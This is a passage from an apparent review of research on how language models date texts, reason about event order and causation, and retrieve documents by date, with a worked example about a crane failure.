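With only ten tokens, less than most sentences, every language model did worse than the baseline. Claude and GPT-4o did better at 100 tokens, but this may be partly because they recognized the texts. The study's sample passage is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which a model can date without using any evidence from its language. Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may have seen the test texts in training. The models are also old, and a 70-year period is too wide to show which of two letters from the same decade came first.

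*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) notes that people are not especially good at dating short passages precisely, so the researchers trained a model to do it. *Chronologic* (2026) uses a similar model, trained on 66,000 passages, with 2,000 from each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s. The model gives a probability for each decade instead of a single year, so users can see when two decades are about equally likely.

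### Remembering a date or reading it

Some apparently good dating results come from a model remembering a work's date. For *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025), Fittschen, Li and colleagues needed dates for books in Project Gutenberg. They tested models on 1,054 works from 1550 to 1850, giving them only the title and author of each. GPT-4o came within a year of the right date for 82% of the works, GPT-4 for 74% and Llama 3.3 70B for 63%.

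The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o because the researchers looked for better evidence only about works that the model had got wrong, then accepted either the old or the new date as correct. They warn that the method may not work for less well-documented texts. It doesn't help with an unpublished letter or a company memo.

Momen and colleagues found much lower scores when models answered from memory about 7,168 books that Project Gutenberg had added since January 2022. Three small models gave the exact year in only 9% or 10% of their answers. The models' smaller size and the stricter scoring probably contributed, and recently added books may be more obscure. The table shows how one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, performed when the researchers gave it more information.

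| Material supplied | Books with an answer | Exact year, among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 9% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 93% | 29% |
| Passages from the book, found by search | 99% | 57% |
| The first pages | 95% | 65% |
| Results of a web search | 72% | 78% |
| The first and last pages | 99% | 84% |

The web search gave the right year for about 56% of all books, against 83% for the first and last pages. It left more than a quarter of the books without an answer, but was almost as accurate as those pages on the rest. The first and last pages often state a year, so the model mainly had to find the date rather than infer it from the style. When it was wrong, its typical error was six years.

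### When the evidence allows several years

A precise date can be worse than a range if the evidence does not support it. *Automated, auditable dating of the Babylonian Astronomical Diaries with language models* (2026) describes a system that dates clay tablets by comparing the sky events they record with calculated positions. Many of these events repeat at regular intervals, so several years can fit one tablet equally well. The system assigns a single year to only 10 of 417 records. For the others, it lists the candidate years in order with the evidence for each, so historians can narrow the choice with other clues, such as the names of kings.

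The Tsiolkovsky catalogue also has a separate column showing which dates were inferred. Archivists worked out the dates of 155 of the 1,969 dated files from their contents and put those dates in square brackets. Anyone using the files to argue that one idea came before another can therefore check whether the argument depends on an inferred date.

By contrast, *Time-R1* (2025) prompts a model for the month of a news event and requires a best guess even if the information is ambiguous. This makes scoring easier, but on a timeline such a guess would look the same as a date stated in a document.

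### Reports that may be out of date

Even an undated text can contain signs that its information will become outdated. *NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied how news articles change after publication. Professional journalists labelled 9,200 pairs of sentences from older and newer versions, separating factual updates from changes of style or background. The researchers then tested whether a model could predict from the older version alone which sentences would get a factual update.

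In a sample of 100 sentences, half of those that later changed described recent events, compared with 8% of the others. Only 10% of the changed sentences contained description, compared with 50% of the rest. Sentences such as "His trial has not yet started" were among the most likely to change.

GPT-4 made little use of these signs. Its best F1 score for finding sentences that would change was 15.4 out of 100, compared with 25.4 for a small model trained for the task and 41.2 for a former journalist. Its overall accuracy was about 85%, but only because most sentences did not change.

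The researchers next tested whether GPT-4 would hold back from answering when its information might be out of date. In one example, GPT-4 was given only a sentence from an old report, which said that the White House was on lockdown after a vehicle hit a barrier, and a user's question, "Can I visit the White House right now?" A later version of the report said that the lockdown lasted about an hour.

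GPT-4 also wrote the test questions, some about facts that had not changed and others about facts that probably had. The table gives percentages, and its last row is calculated from the first.

| Warning in the prompt | Held back, unchanged facts | Held back, probably changed facts | Right decision, unchanged facts | Right decision, probably changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 55.9 | 38.8 |
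| Some information may be outdated | 30.0 | 98.8 | 52.9 | 64.7 |
| Predicted likelihood of an update | 10.6 | 95.9 | 59.4 | 67.1 |
| Whether an update really happened | 12.4 | 94.1 | 57.6 | 66.5 |
| Holding back every time | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 61.2 |

Without a warning, GPT-4 was never cautious. With a general warning, it was cautious on nearly all questions about facts that might have changed, but also on about 30% of questions about unchanged facts. Adding the predictions reduced this unnecessary caution and worked about as well as telling GPT-4 whether an update had happened.

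This result is only slightly better than much simpler rules would give, although Spangher and colleagues treat it as near the best possible. Always holding back would have been right for 61.2% of the questions about probably changed facts, six points below the score with predictions. Always answering would have been right for 55.9% of the questions about unchanged facts, against 59.4% with predictions. The test also counts holding back as correct when the old sentence does not contain the answer, so the scores do not measure only whether GPT-4 recognised outdated information.

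The biggest limitation for dated documents is that GPT-4 had only the old sentence and the question, without the date of either. A lockdown reported ten minutes ago is probably still in place, but one reported yesterday has almost certainly ended. A model that has both dates can compare the time elapsed with how long such events usually last, and current models may do this much better than GPT-4 did.

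## Causal explanations that follow the order of telling

Once a model has put events in order, a user may ask it why one of them happened. The model can get the cause wrong in at least three ways.

| Error | What a model might write about the crane | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first-mentioned event as the cause | The failure cracked the crane | The accident report comes first in the input, but someone saw the crack six days before the failure |
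| Taking any earlier event as the cause | The order of 5 May led to the failure | The order came first, but nothing in the documents connects it to the failure |
| Naming a cause that came after its effect | The crane failed because the crew ignored the 30-tonne limit | That limit took effect four weeks after the failure |

The claim that the failure cracked the crane puts the two events in the wrong order and also makes the later one the cause of the earlier one. The same errors can occur with any story told backwards, where the last event is mentioned first. A wrong answer about such a story may come from following the order of the text, so it does not show that the model overlooked a date.

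### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this problem in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, first posted in October 2024. They had a language model invent events, link them into chains in which each event causes the next, and write roughly 2,500 short narratives, whereas earlier tests had mostly used short questions about a single cause. Some of the narratives run from cause to effect, and others from effect to cause.

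In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The backward version opens with the fundraiser, credits it to the generous guests at the wine tasting, and then explains that the exhibition had led to the tasting. It states both causal links with phrases such as "because of" and "as a result of". Researchers who had not seen the chains read a sample of 100 narratives and recovered the right order 98% of the time.

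The models were then asked whether one event had directly or indirectly caused another. GPT-4o did very well on the forward narratives. On the backward ones, it often took the event mentioned earlier as the cause, and its accuracy tended to fall as the chains grew longer. Neither asking it to reason step by step nor showing it worked examples first noticeably helped, although one of the examples was a backward story with the right answer.

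The researchers did get better answers when they asked the model to arrange all the events in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and then read the answers off the graph without consulting the model again. This worked as well for backward narratives as for forward ones. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model both its own graph and the narrative and asked the question again. GPT-4o could evidently work out the causal chain from the text and still give answers that contradicted it. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the graph makes a model take the whole story into account, and that being given the story again leads it to go back to using the shortcut.

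The graph method also had an advantage over the direct questions, because the model had to produce a single chain of all the events. Every pair of events in a chain has a causal link, so only the direction was in doubt. The events in the crane documents do not form a chain, because the 5 May order and the crack appear to be unrelated. In a later test with branching stories, where one event had several effects or several causes, drawing a graph first did not clearly improve the answers.

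An experiment with invented facts shows how closely a model can follow word order. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on statements about numbered events, such as "event 12 preceded event 30". They then asked it whether the first event caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither. In the table, X is always the earlier event and the true cause.

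| Wording in training | Right when the test reads "X causes Y" | Right when the test reads "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X first, as in "X preceded Y" | 93% | 2% |
| Y first, as in "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model seems to have learned which number comes first in a sentence and then preferred any statement with the numbers in that order. This is slightly different from believing that the first-mentioned event is the cause. A model with that belief would have got "Y is caused by X" wrong after training on "Y followed X". Mixing the two orders in as little as 10% of the training data reduced the effect.

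### "Was washing" or "washed"

In the backward stories, the effect comes before its cause in the text. Models may behave differently when a text mentions two possible causes and then the effect. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 16 short stories that linguists wrote for experiments with people. In one, Rob deals with the dishes, and Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. After several sentences about her terrible day, there is a loud noise.

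The story has two versions, which differ only in the verb's aspect. "Rob was washing the dishes" leaves the action unfinished, so he could have dropped a plate. "Rob washed the dishes" suggests that he had finished, so the noise more likely came from Alisha's vase.

Seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, had to explain the noise. Like people, they blamed the dishes more often when Rob "was washing" them than when he "washed" them, but most models gave this explanation much less often than people did. The larger models came closer to the human answers. When Rob "washed" the dishes, about a third of people still blamed them, compared with a far smaller share of answers from each of the seven models.

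The story has no right answer, so a model that disagrees with people is not necessarily mistaken. The text mentions the dishes before the flowers, so a model that always took the first-mentioned event as the cause would have blamed the dishes more often than people did. The habit that Yamin and colleagues found in backward stories therefore does not seem to apply to every story.

The models had more trouble with the meaning of the verbs themselves. In another story, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, and the models judged statements about whether she was downstairs. The table gives average percent accuracy over such stories.

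| Verb | Statement | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran | Lena is downstairs | True | 88 | 88 |
| Ran | Lena is not downstairs | False | 89 | 93 |
| Was running | Lena is not downstairs | True | 18 | 71 |
| Was running | Lena is downstairs | False | 35 | 61 |

The expected answers for "was running" are debatable, since Lena may have arrived by the end of the story, and people did not always give those answers. Still, the models treated the action as complete far more often than people did. This could matter in an accident report. If workers "were replacing" the crane's bolts on 3 June, some bolts may have been missing when the crane failed. A model that treated "were replacing" as "replaced" could rule out a possible cause.

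### When the text contradicts expectations

Yamin and colleagues found a second shortcut, in which models rely on cause-and-effect patterns learned in training. In one of their narratives, a stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which unexpectedly makes a woman cheerful. The job therefore led to her good mood in the story, but a model that relies on its general expectations will answer that it did not.

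They tested both shortcuts on CauseNet, a large database of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. A model wrote new sentences about chains of these claims for one set of narratives, and the researchers used the original sentences for another. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B again did worse on backward narratives, especially long ones, and extracting a graph again removed most of the difference.

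To test the effect of expectations, the researchers first asked the model which links were unusual. It picked about 5% of them, including one from the erosion of stream banks to higher prices. The researchers then collected 100 narratives with such links and 100 without, all told forwards so that a reversed order could not cause errors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Narratives | Link | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer from the graph |
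|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Expected | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model | Unexpected | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Original web sentences | Expected | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Original web sentences | Unexpected | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

With direct questions, accuracy was 33 to 39 points lower for unexpected links than for expected ones. Step-by-step reasoning recovered only about six of those points. The graph scores are much better but may overstate what the models understood, because these narratives ran forwards and a model could produce the right chain just by listing the events in the order of the text.

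Some answers marked wrong may also have been reasonable. One chain made from web sentences runs from bankruptcy to bad credit, rejection and anger, but its text joins a passage about rejected loan applications to one about bullies who are angry at being rejected. A careful reader could deny that bankruptcy caused the bullies' anger. Such shifts in meaning may be more common among unexpected links, but they probably do not explain the large gap in the narratives that a model wrote as a coherent whole.

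Overloading is the expected explanation for the crane accident, and a lower weight limit afterward fits it well. A model could therefore blame an overload even though the documents do not give the weight of the load.

The models Yamin and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on current reasoning models. Indirect evidence on whether reasoning makes models rely less on expectations is mixed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares how well models understand complicated sentences when the content is plausible and when it is implausible. At the third level of complexity, reasoning reduced DeepSeek's accuracy gap between the two from 28 points to 4 on easy questions. On medium questions it widened the gap from 4 points to 29, as accuracy rose from 62% to 85% for plausible sentences but slipped from 58% to 56% for implausible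 ones.

### Blaming whatever came before

A model can also get the order of events right but wrongly infer causation from it. When Joshi and colleagues varied the order in which their training sentences mentioned events, Llama 2 stopped relying on that order but began to infer that one event had caused another merely because it happened first, an error known as the *post hoc* fallacy.

Llama 2 also had difficulty inferring causes from better evidence, such as the statement "if it had not rained, the pavement would not have been wet," which strongly suggests that the rain was the cause. Larger versions of the model did no better. These results concern facts learned in training, so they may not carry over to documents in a model's context.

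The *post hoc* fallacy is easy to commit with market news, because something always happens before a price moves. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. A contract's price roughly reflects how likely traders think the event is. The researchers gave a model the price before and after a change, along with recent news. The model scored each article from 0 to 1 for how well it explained the change, and could also answer that none of them did.

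One contract concerned whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by 0.21 to 0.40 percentage points in December 2025. The implied probability rose from 69% to 84%. The model gave a score of 0.95 to an article reporting that the bank would consider the pros and cons of an increase. This attribution is sound, at least in the sense that the article was published before the probability rose and contained relevant news consistent with a higher probability.

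Another contract concerned whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. Its implied probability fell from 32% to 22.5% and later recovered. The model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat. It often used the same article to explain both rises and falls in other Ethereum contracts. The article was about Ethereum but gave no reason for any of these changes.

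How common such errors are is hard to estimate because nobody knows the true cause of each price change, but the results varied widely by model. Qwen3.5 397B attributed 11.9% of the changes to the news, while the smaller Qwen3 32B attributed 47.8% to it, so the two models disagreed on at least 35.9% of the changes.

The options did not include articles published after the second of the two prices, which rules out most, but not all, articles that came too late to have caused the price change. The researchers used one closing price a day, so an article could still have appeared after the price moved and before the market closed.

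### Causes that came after their effects

With dated documents, the most concerning error is explaining an event by something that happened later. Joshi and colleagues' results are encouraging because Llama 2 correctly inferred that a later event could not have caused an earlier one.

Tests on long texts also suggest that models seldom swap cause and effect. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each contain a causal diagram. They removed the diagram and explicit references to it, then asked models to rebuild it from the remaining text. The diagrams average 25 factors and 37 links.

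Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 score for factors and links together, at 0.535, but scored only 0.297 on a stricter count of links that match the authors' diagram. The models mostly missed links or drew different ones. In a paper about farming in the Qinba Mountains, rainfall, sunshine and farmland all affect the grain harvest. DeepSeek R1 left out rainfall and sunshine and connected farmland to cash crops instead.

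Reversed links were rare. Of all the links that Claude Opus 4.5 drew, 33.2% matched one in the diagram, including 0.9% that pointed the wrong way. Reversed links therefore made up about 3% of its matching links, and between 2% and 5% for each of the ten models. Saklad and colleagues report a lower figure, at most 1.1% of matching links, but their numbers add up only if the percentages are shares of all the links drawn.

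This is weaker evidence about chronology than it seems, because a model could get every arrow in the diagrams right without comparing two dates. Rainfall and grain harvests vary from year to year, and a link between them has no single date. About 90% of the diagrams also contain loops, in which a factor affects others that in turn affect it.

The closest test to reading a pile of dated documents is a competition described in *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It has 2,831 questions about the direct causes of real events from 2016 to 2025. Each topic comes with about 20 news reports, some irrelevant, and each question has four options, several of which can be right. One question asks why videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, spread on social media. The right answer is that a man fired at Abe twice. The wrong options include the arrest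 of the suspect and Abe's appointment to a government post in the early 2000s.

Some of the wrong options in the competition are events that happened after the effect, so a system that chooses one has made the error in question. But the official score treats all wrong options alike, so it doesn't measure how often this happened. The answer key is also uncertain, because causes are often a matter of judgement. Agreement among the three people who checked the causal links was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

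Researchers have measured causal errors in undated stories told backward, but apparently not how often a model that can see the dates names a cause that came after its effect. The concern that models make this error is mostly inferred from related failures. Sakhawat and colleagues found that newer models still put some flashbacks in the wrong order, which could lead them to name the wrong cause. Zhang and colleagues' questions about running news stories also test order rather than cause.

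The inference is plausible for models that lose track of the order. It is less plausible for a strong model that first writes out the dates, because the model can then compare them and rule out any supposed cause that came after its effect.

Cao and colleagues' questions could provide the missing measurement of whether a model is worse at rejecting later events than other wrong answers. Their wrong options come from three groups: later events, events that merely share names or keywords with the effect, and background factors. Researchers could count how often a model chooses from each group, relative to how often that group appears.

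## Preparing the documents: sorting, timelines and date-aware retrieval

A system can prevent some of the errors described so far by choosing documents by date, labeling and sorting them, and having the model write a timeline before it answers. It can also check the answer afterwards. All of these steps rely on dates, so one wrong date can cause errors in several of them.

### Why matching by meaning ignores time

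Many search programs turn each passage and each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Two versions of a rule have almost the same embedding, and including a date or version number in the question makes little difference.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a programming library. One of its components gained a "bias" setting in version 2.1. For a question about this setting in version 2.0, an ordinary search program ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages discuss the setting and the 2.0 page doesn't mention it.

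Search programs react to dates, but crudely. In *MRAG*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) varied the date in a passage and the wording of the question. Three programs gave their highest scores when the years matched, even if the question asked about a time "before" or "after" that year. But the passage needed to answer a question may have an earlier date. For example, a question about Britain's prime minister "as of 6 May 2021" needs a passage about Boris Johnson taking office on 24 July 2019. Likewise, a search for the crane's limit on 3 June could favour the accident report, which contains that date, over the manual, which contains the limit.

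### Separating the subject from the date

To measure this weakness, the same researchers built TempRAGEval, a test of 1,000 questions. They took questions from two older collections, TimeQA and SituatedQA, and rewrote most of them so that the dates no longer matched the evidence but the answer stayed the same. For example, a question about who owned the *Arnolfini Portrait* between July and November 1842 can become one about its last owner after 1700, and the answer is still the National Gallery. On the SituatedQA questions, the top result of a strong search system contained the answer 85.8% of the time before rewriting and 54.7% afterwards.

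Their own system, MRAG, splits a question into its subject and its time limit. It finds passages on the subject, breaks them into sentences and adds one-sentence summaries of the best passages. Each sentence then gets the score

s = similarity to the subject × fit with the time limit.

A simple rule calculates how well a sentence's date fits the question. For example, if the question asks for the latest event before 1981, a sentence dated 1970 gets about 0.9. The table gives results in percent.

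| Measure | Questions from | Ordinary search | MRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right evidence in the first five results | TimeQA, rewritten | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| Right evidence in the first five results | SituatedQA, rewritten | 45.3 | 59.2 |
| Exact answers from Llama 3.1 8B | TimeQA | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| Exact answers from Llama 3.1 8B | SituatedQA | 60.0 | 65.8 |

The method roughly doubles the computation needed, and its summaries can introduce wrong dates. One passage mentioned that the Anaheim Ducks, an ice-hockey team, won a playoff series in 2009. In the summary, this became a Stanley Cup win in 2009, but the team had won the Cup in 2007. MRAG limits the effect of such errors by using the summaries only for ranking and giving the answering model the original passages.

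Sentences with several dates are harder to handle, because MRAG uses whichever date best fits the question. The crane order mentions both 5 May and 1 July. For a question about the latest limit before 3 June, MRAG would match the order on 5 May and could rank it above the manual, although the order's limit was not yet in force.

Finding evidence from the right period remains difficult. *TEMPO* (2026) tested 12 search systems on 1,730 complex questions from Stack Exchange, and the best scored 32 out of 100 for the ranking of its first ten results.

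### Searching within one version

VersionRAG handles time more strictly by searching only the version a question concerns. It stores a document name and version with every passage and uses a model to work out which version to search. It also compares each version with the next in advance and stores a description of every change. These descriptions help with facts that no document states. For example, the Python 3.13 documentation describes a feature missing from the 3.12 documentation, but neither says that 3.13 added it.

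Stuhlmann and colleagues tested the system on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about successive versions of five UK Acts of Parliament. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.4-mini.

| System | Software | UK legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 40.5 | 24.5 |
| Search within the right version | 87.4 | 70.4 |
| The same, with stored changes | 94.4 | 74.8 |

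Most of the gain comes from restricting the search to the right version. On software, a much simpler program that only filtered passages by their version labels scored 85.5%. The more elaborate system, using the same index but without stored changes, scored 86.1%, which is not significantly higher. The stored changes helped most with changes that no text states, raising accuracy from 59% to 86%. The gain could be smaller in everyday use, because the test has about equal numbers of six kinds of question, most of which depend on versions.

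Gaps in the collection made the answers less precise but not less accurate. With only 26% of the versions kept, the system named the exact version that introduced a change 20% of the time, but in 85% of cases it correctly named the two remaining versions that the change fell between.

For the crane, VersionRAG's main limitation is that it looks up version numbers and cannot convert a date into a version. A question about 3 June would first need the rule for finding the version in force, and the paper leaves the dates on which laws take effect to future work. Publication dates cannot replace that rule. For example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10.

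### Favouring recent passages

Another approach keeps all versions but ranks newer ones higher. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Whenever a fact changed between copies, a model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer. For example, the median income in New Zealand's Otago region was $30,000 in the October copy and $39,100 in the November copy. An editor had probably added newer statistics, since incomes surely didn't rise 30% in a month.

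The researchers gave their search engine a formula that lowers a document's score as it ages. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the first five results included each kind of document.

| Search | Current document | Outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| Without the age formula | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| With the age formula | 70.2 | 49.5 |

The formula removed many outdated documents, but it also pushed out some current ones, perhaps because recent pages on other subjects moved up in the ranking. A method called MRAG, presumably the one described above, showed the same pattern more strongly in a related test. It cut the share of searches that found an outdated passage from 55% to 6%, but the share that found a current one also fell, from 73% to 32%.

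All the questions in HoH ask for the current answer, which is the best case for favouring recent documents. On questions about the past, the formula has the same fault as the re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested. Given a question about the crane's limit on 3 June, the formula would rank the manual last.

### Dates in the prompt and the order of passages

Even a good search will sometimes return an outdated passage, so the prompt has to help the model recognise it. Ouyang and colleagues included the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told the model to give an up-to-date answer. This was clearly not enough to solve the problem, but the study does not show how much it helped, because they used the same prompt in every run with passages.

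Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly when given a current passage and two irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell to 81%. The same change reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 78% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 77% to 54%. The share of wrong answers, as opposed to admissions of uncertainty, at least tripled for all three models.

The researchers also tried sorting the passages by date. The table gives the percentage of right answers when each model saw one current and one outdated passage.

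| Model | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 81.1 |

A model that relied on the dates would do equally well in both orders. The two Llama models did better when the current passage came first, and the other two did better when it came last. No single order is therefore safe for every model, although newer models may be less sensitive. Sorting also depends on correct dates. If the passages had been mislabelled, sorting newest first would have put the outdated one first, which is the order in which the Llama models did worse.

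### Matching a sequence of events

A researcher may want reports of events that happened in a particular order, such as a storm, then damage to roads, then the arrival of aid. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* tests whether ranking models can find such reports, using 6,079 disaster reports and 50 event sequences. Before any search, GPT-5.2 sorted each report's sentences by when the events happened, without changing their wording.

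A scoring program then rated how well each sentence matched each event in the query. One method picked the best matches regardless of order. The other required the matching sentences to follow the order of the query. Both used the same formula for a query with m events:

score = (sum of match ratings − penalties for unmatched events) / m + α × (matched events / m),

where α sets the weight given to covering the whole query.

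Suppose the query is "someone sees a crack, then the crane fails", but in a report the crane fails before inspectors find a crack. A good match scores 0.9, a poor match 0.1, and an unmatched event −0.2. If order doesn't matter, both events match and the score is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 + α = 0.9 + α. If order matters, only one event can have a good match, and the score falls to (0.9 − 0.2)/2 + α/2 = 0.35 + α/2.

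Preserving the order helped considerably. The table gives the average percentage of relevant reports that appeared in the first ten results.

| Scoring program | Whole report at once | Events matched in any order | Events matched in query order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 48 | 50 | 62 |
| BGE | 47 | 41 | 60 |

Merely telling another program, Qwen3-Rerank, to consider the order of events left its result at 59%.

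Sorting the sentences with GPT-5.2 contributed little. With the sentences in their original order, the two programs found 60% and 57% of the relevant reports, which was not significantly different from the results with sorted sentences. Shuffling the sentences reduced these figures to 48% and 43%. Disaster reports already describe events mostly in chronological order, so sorting might matter more for texts with many flashbacks. GPT-5.2 also judged which reports were relevant, which could have favoured its own sorting, but the good results with the original order suggest that this does not explain the gain.

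### Writing a timeline before answering

Once the documents are in the context, a system can ask the model to write out a timeline before it answers. *Narrative-of-Thought* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2024) tested an early version of this idea. It gave small models a jumbled list of events and had them write a short story linking the events before ordering them. The average F1 of Llama 3 8B over three tests rose from 24.7 to 42.2, compared with 30.0 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the models had no documents to consult, so they had to rely on how such events usually unfold. For a real accident, that could produce a plausible story with the events in the wrong order.

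In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) asked GPT-4o for the order of every pair of marked events in texts from MATRES and OmniTemp, a new collection of news summaries. The last column gives the average number of contradictions per OmniTemp document.

| Method | F1, OmniTemp | F1, MATRES | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each pair separately | 67.2 | 56.6 | 29 |
| Ask about all pairs at once | 62.3 | 59.0 | 10 |
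| Write a timeline, then give all pairs | 68.5 | 58.4 | 7 |
| Do this five times and take the majority | 72.4 | 58.0 | 9 |
| Do this five times and remove contradictions | 74.5 | 63.0 | 0 |

Writing a timeline first helped on OmniTemp, where the two events can be far apart in the text, but not on MATRES, where they are in the same or neighbouring sentences.

The last method looks for the consistent order that agrees with the most votes from the five runs. Suppose all five runs put the crack before the failure, four put the failure before the new limit, and two put the crack before the new limit. Majority voting then gives a loop in which the crack comes before the failure, the failure before the limit, and the limit before the crack. Reversing the last relation, so that the crack comes before the limit, gives a consistent order that agrees with 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 votes. Reversing either of the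 other two relations instead would give at most nine.

Voting cannot correct an error that all the runs share, such as placing the crack on 4 June by counting back from the wrong document date. These errors matter in practice, because supplying the right dates clearly improved Min and colleagues' timelines.

It is also unclear how much a better timeline improves the final answer, because Eirew and colleagues scored only the relations between events. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of a causal graph disappeared when the model was given the story again. Answering from the timeline alone might avoid that problem, but any mistake in the timeline would carry over into the answer.

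### Asking the opposite question

A system can also check an answer about the order of two events by asking about the opposite order. If the model says yes to both questions, at least one answer must be wrong. In *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, Kim and Hwang (2025) had a model change a question such as "Did they marry after they moved to Maine?" to use "before", answer the new question, and then answer the original, taking the new question and its answer into account.

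On one set of questions about the order of two events, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 65.4% to 75.9% and GPT-4o's from 86.4% to 93.8%. Having GPT-4o review its own answer instead raised its accuracy almost as much, to 93.1%.

Kim and Hwang also report that GPT-4o's inconsistency fell from 20.1% to 8.0%. However, they count a group of related questions as inconsistent if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that reversed the order of two events in both answers would count as inconsistent even though its answers agreed, so the drop doesn't measure how many contradictions the method removed.

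The method helped little when questions involved explicit years. On one such test, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.0% with it and 43.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. For dated documents, comparing the dates directly is probably a better check. The reversed question is more useful for phrases such as "after the inspection", which give an order but no date.

### A procedure for the crane

The steps below combine these methods to work out which limit applied on 3 June and what could have caused the failure. No study has tested the whole sequence.

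1. **Fix the question date.** It is 3 June 2025 for both questions, whenever someone asks them.
2. **Retrieve by subject.** Search for everything about this crane, including texts that amend or withdraw its rules, without favouring recent documents. The accident report is newer than the failure but may help to explain it.
3. **Extract the dates.** Record each event with its source, and keep the event date and document date separate. Leave out collection dates. Mark any date that the model has inferred.
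4. **Add end dates and sort by event date.** Take the manual's end date from the order, since stated end dates greatly helped the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' study.

| Event date | Event | Source and document date | Holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 40-tonne limit takes effect | Manual, 2 January | 30 June, according to the order |
| 5 May | Managers issue the order | Order, 5 May | – |
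| 28 May | Someone sees a crack | Letter, 10 June | – |
| 3 June | The crane fails | Accident report, 20 June | – |
| 1 July | 30-tonne limit takes effect | Order, 5 May | No end stated |

5. **Choose the version by calculation.** The period from 2 January to 30 June contains 3 June, so the limit was 40 tonnes. A short program can make this comparison.
6. **Rule out impossible causes.** The timeline rules out a breach of the 30-tonne limit and leaves the crack as a possible but unproven cause.
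7. **Check the dates that matter most.** Go back to the order for the words "from 1 July" and to the letter for the date of the crack. A different date for either could change the answer. If the order had taken effect on 1 June, for example, the limit on the day of the failure would have been 30 tonnes.
8. **Change the presentation order and ask again.** If the answer changes, the model may be relying on position. If it stays the same, a wrong date in the table could still have misled the model both times, so this check cannot replace the previous one.

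## Historical research: scattered sources and knowledge of what came later

Historians who reconstruct an episode have to put scattered accounts on one timeline and read each source without assuming its author knew what happened next. Hindsight helps with the timeline, because a late source may supply a date that an early one lacks, but it makes the second task harder. Someone who knows that a general won a battle can easily read confidence into a letter the general wrote the night before. A model that has to explain an event from old sources needs both skills, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

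### One recovery in three chapters

The *Shiji*, a history of China down to about 94 BC, devotes many chapters to individual people, so one war can appear in several of them. *AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the war that brought the Han dynasty to power. After a crushing defeat at Pengcheng, the future emperor Liu Bang escaped with a few dozen horsemen, yet his army soon recovered and beat the enemy. The chapter on his rival, Xiang Yu, mentions scattered soldiers rejoining him and a levy of old men and boys from the rear. Liu Bang's own chapter adds reinforcements from other commanders. A third chapter, on his administrator Xiao He, covers household registers, food transport and repeated recruitment.

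The researchers built a system, also called AI Historian, that places such passages on a shared timeline in stages:

1. For each sentence, a model notes the people involved, any expression of time, and whether the sentence belongs to a flashback.
2. The system groups neighbouring sentences that share a time marker into a block. If the marker lacks a year, the system looks for one in earlier blocks.
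3. It moves flashback blocks from their place in the text to their place in the chronology.
4. It searches the other biographies for passages about the same event or phase. If the match is well supported, the dates of one passage limit the possible dates of the other.

The last stage matters for undated sentences, such as the one in Xiao He's biography stating that he became chancellor when Liu Bang became King of Han. Liu Bang's biography places his elevation within a dated sequence. The system links each date to the sentences that support it, so a historian can reject one match without discarding the rest of the timeline.

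### Scoring a range of months

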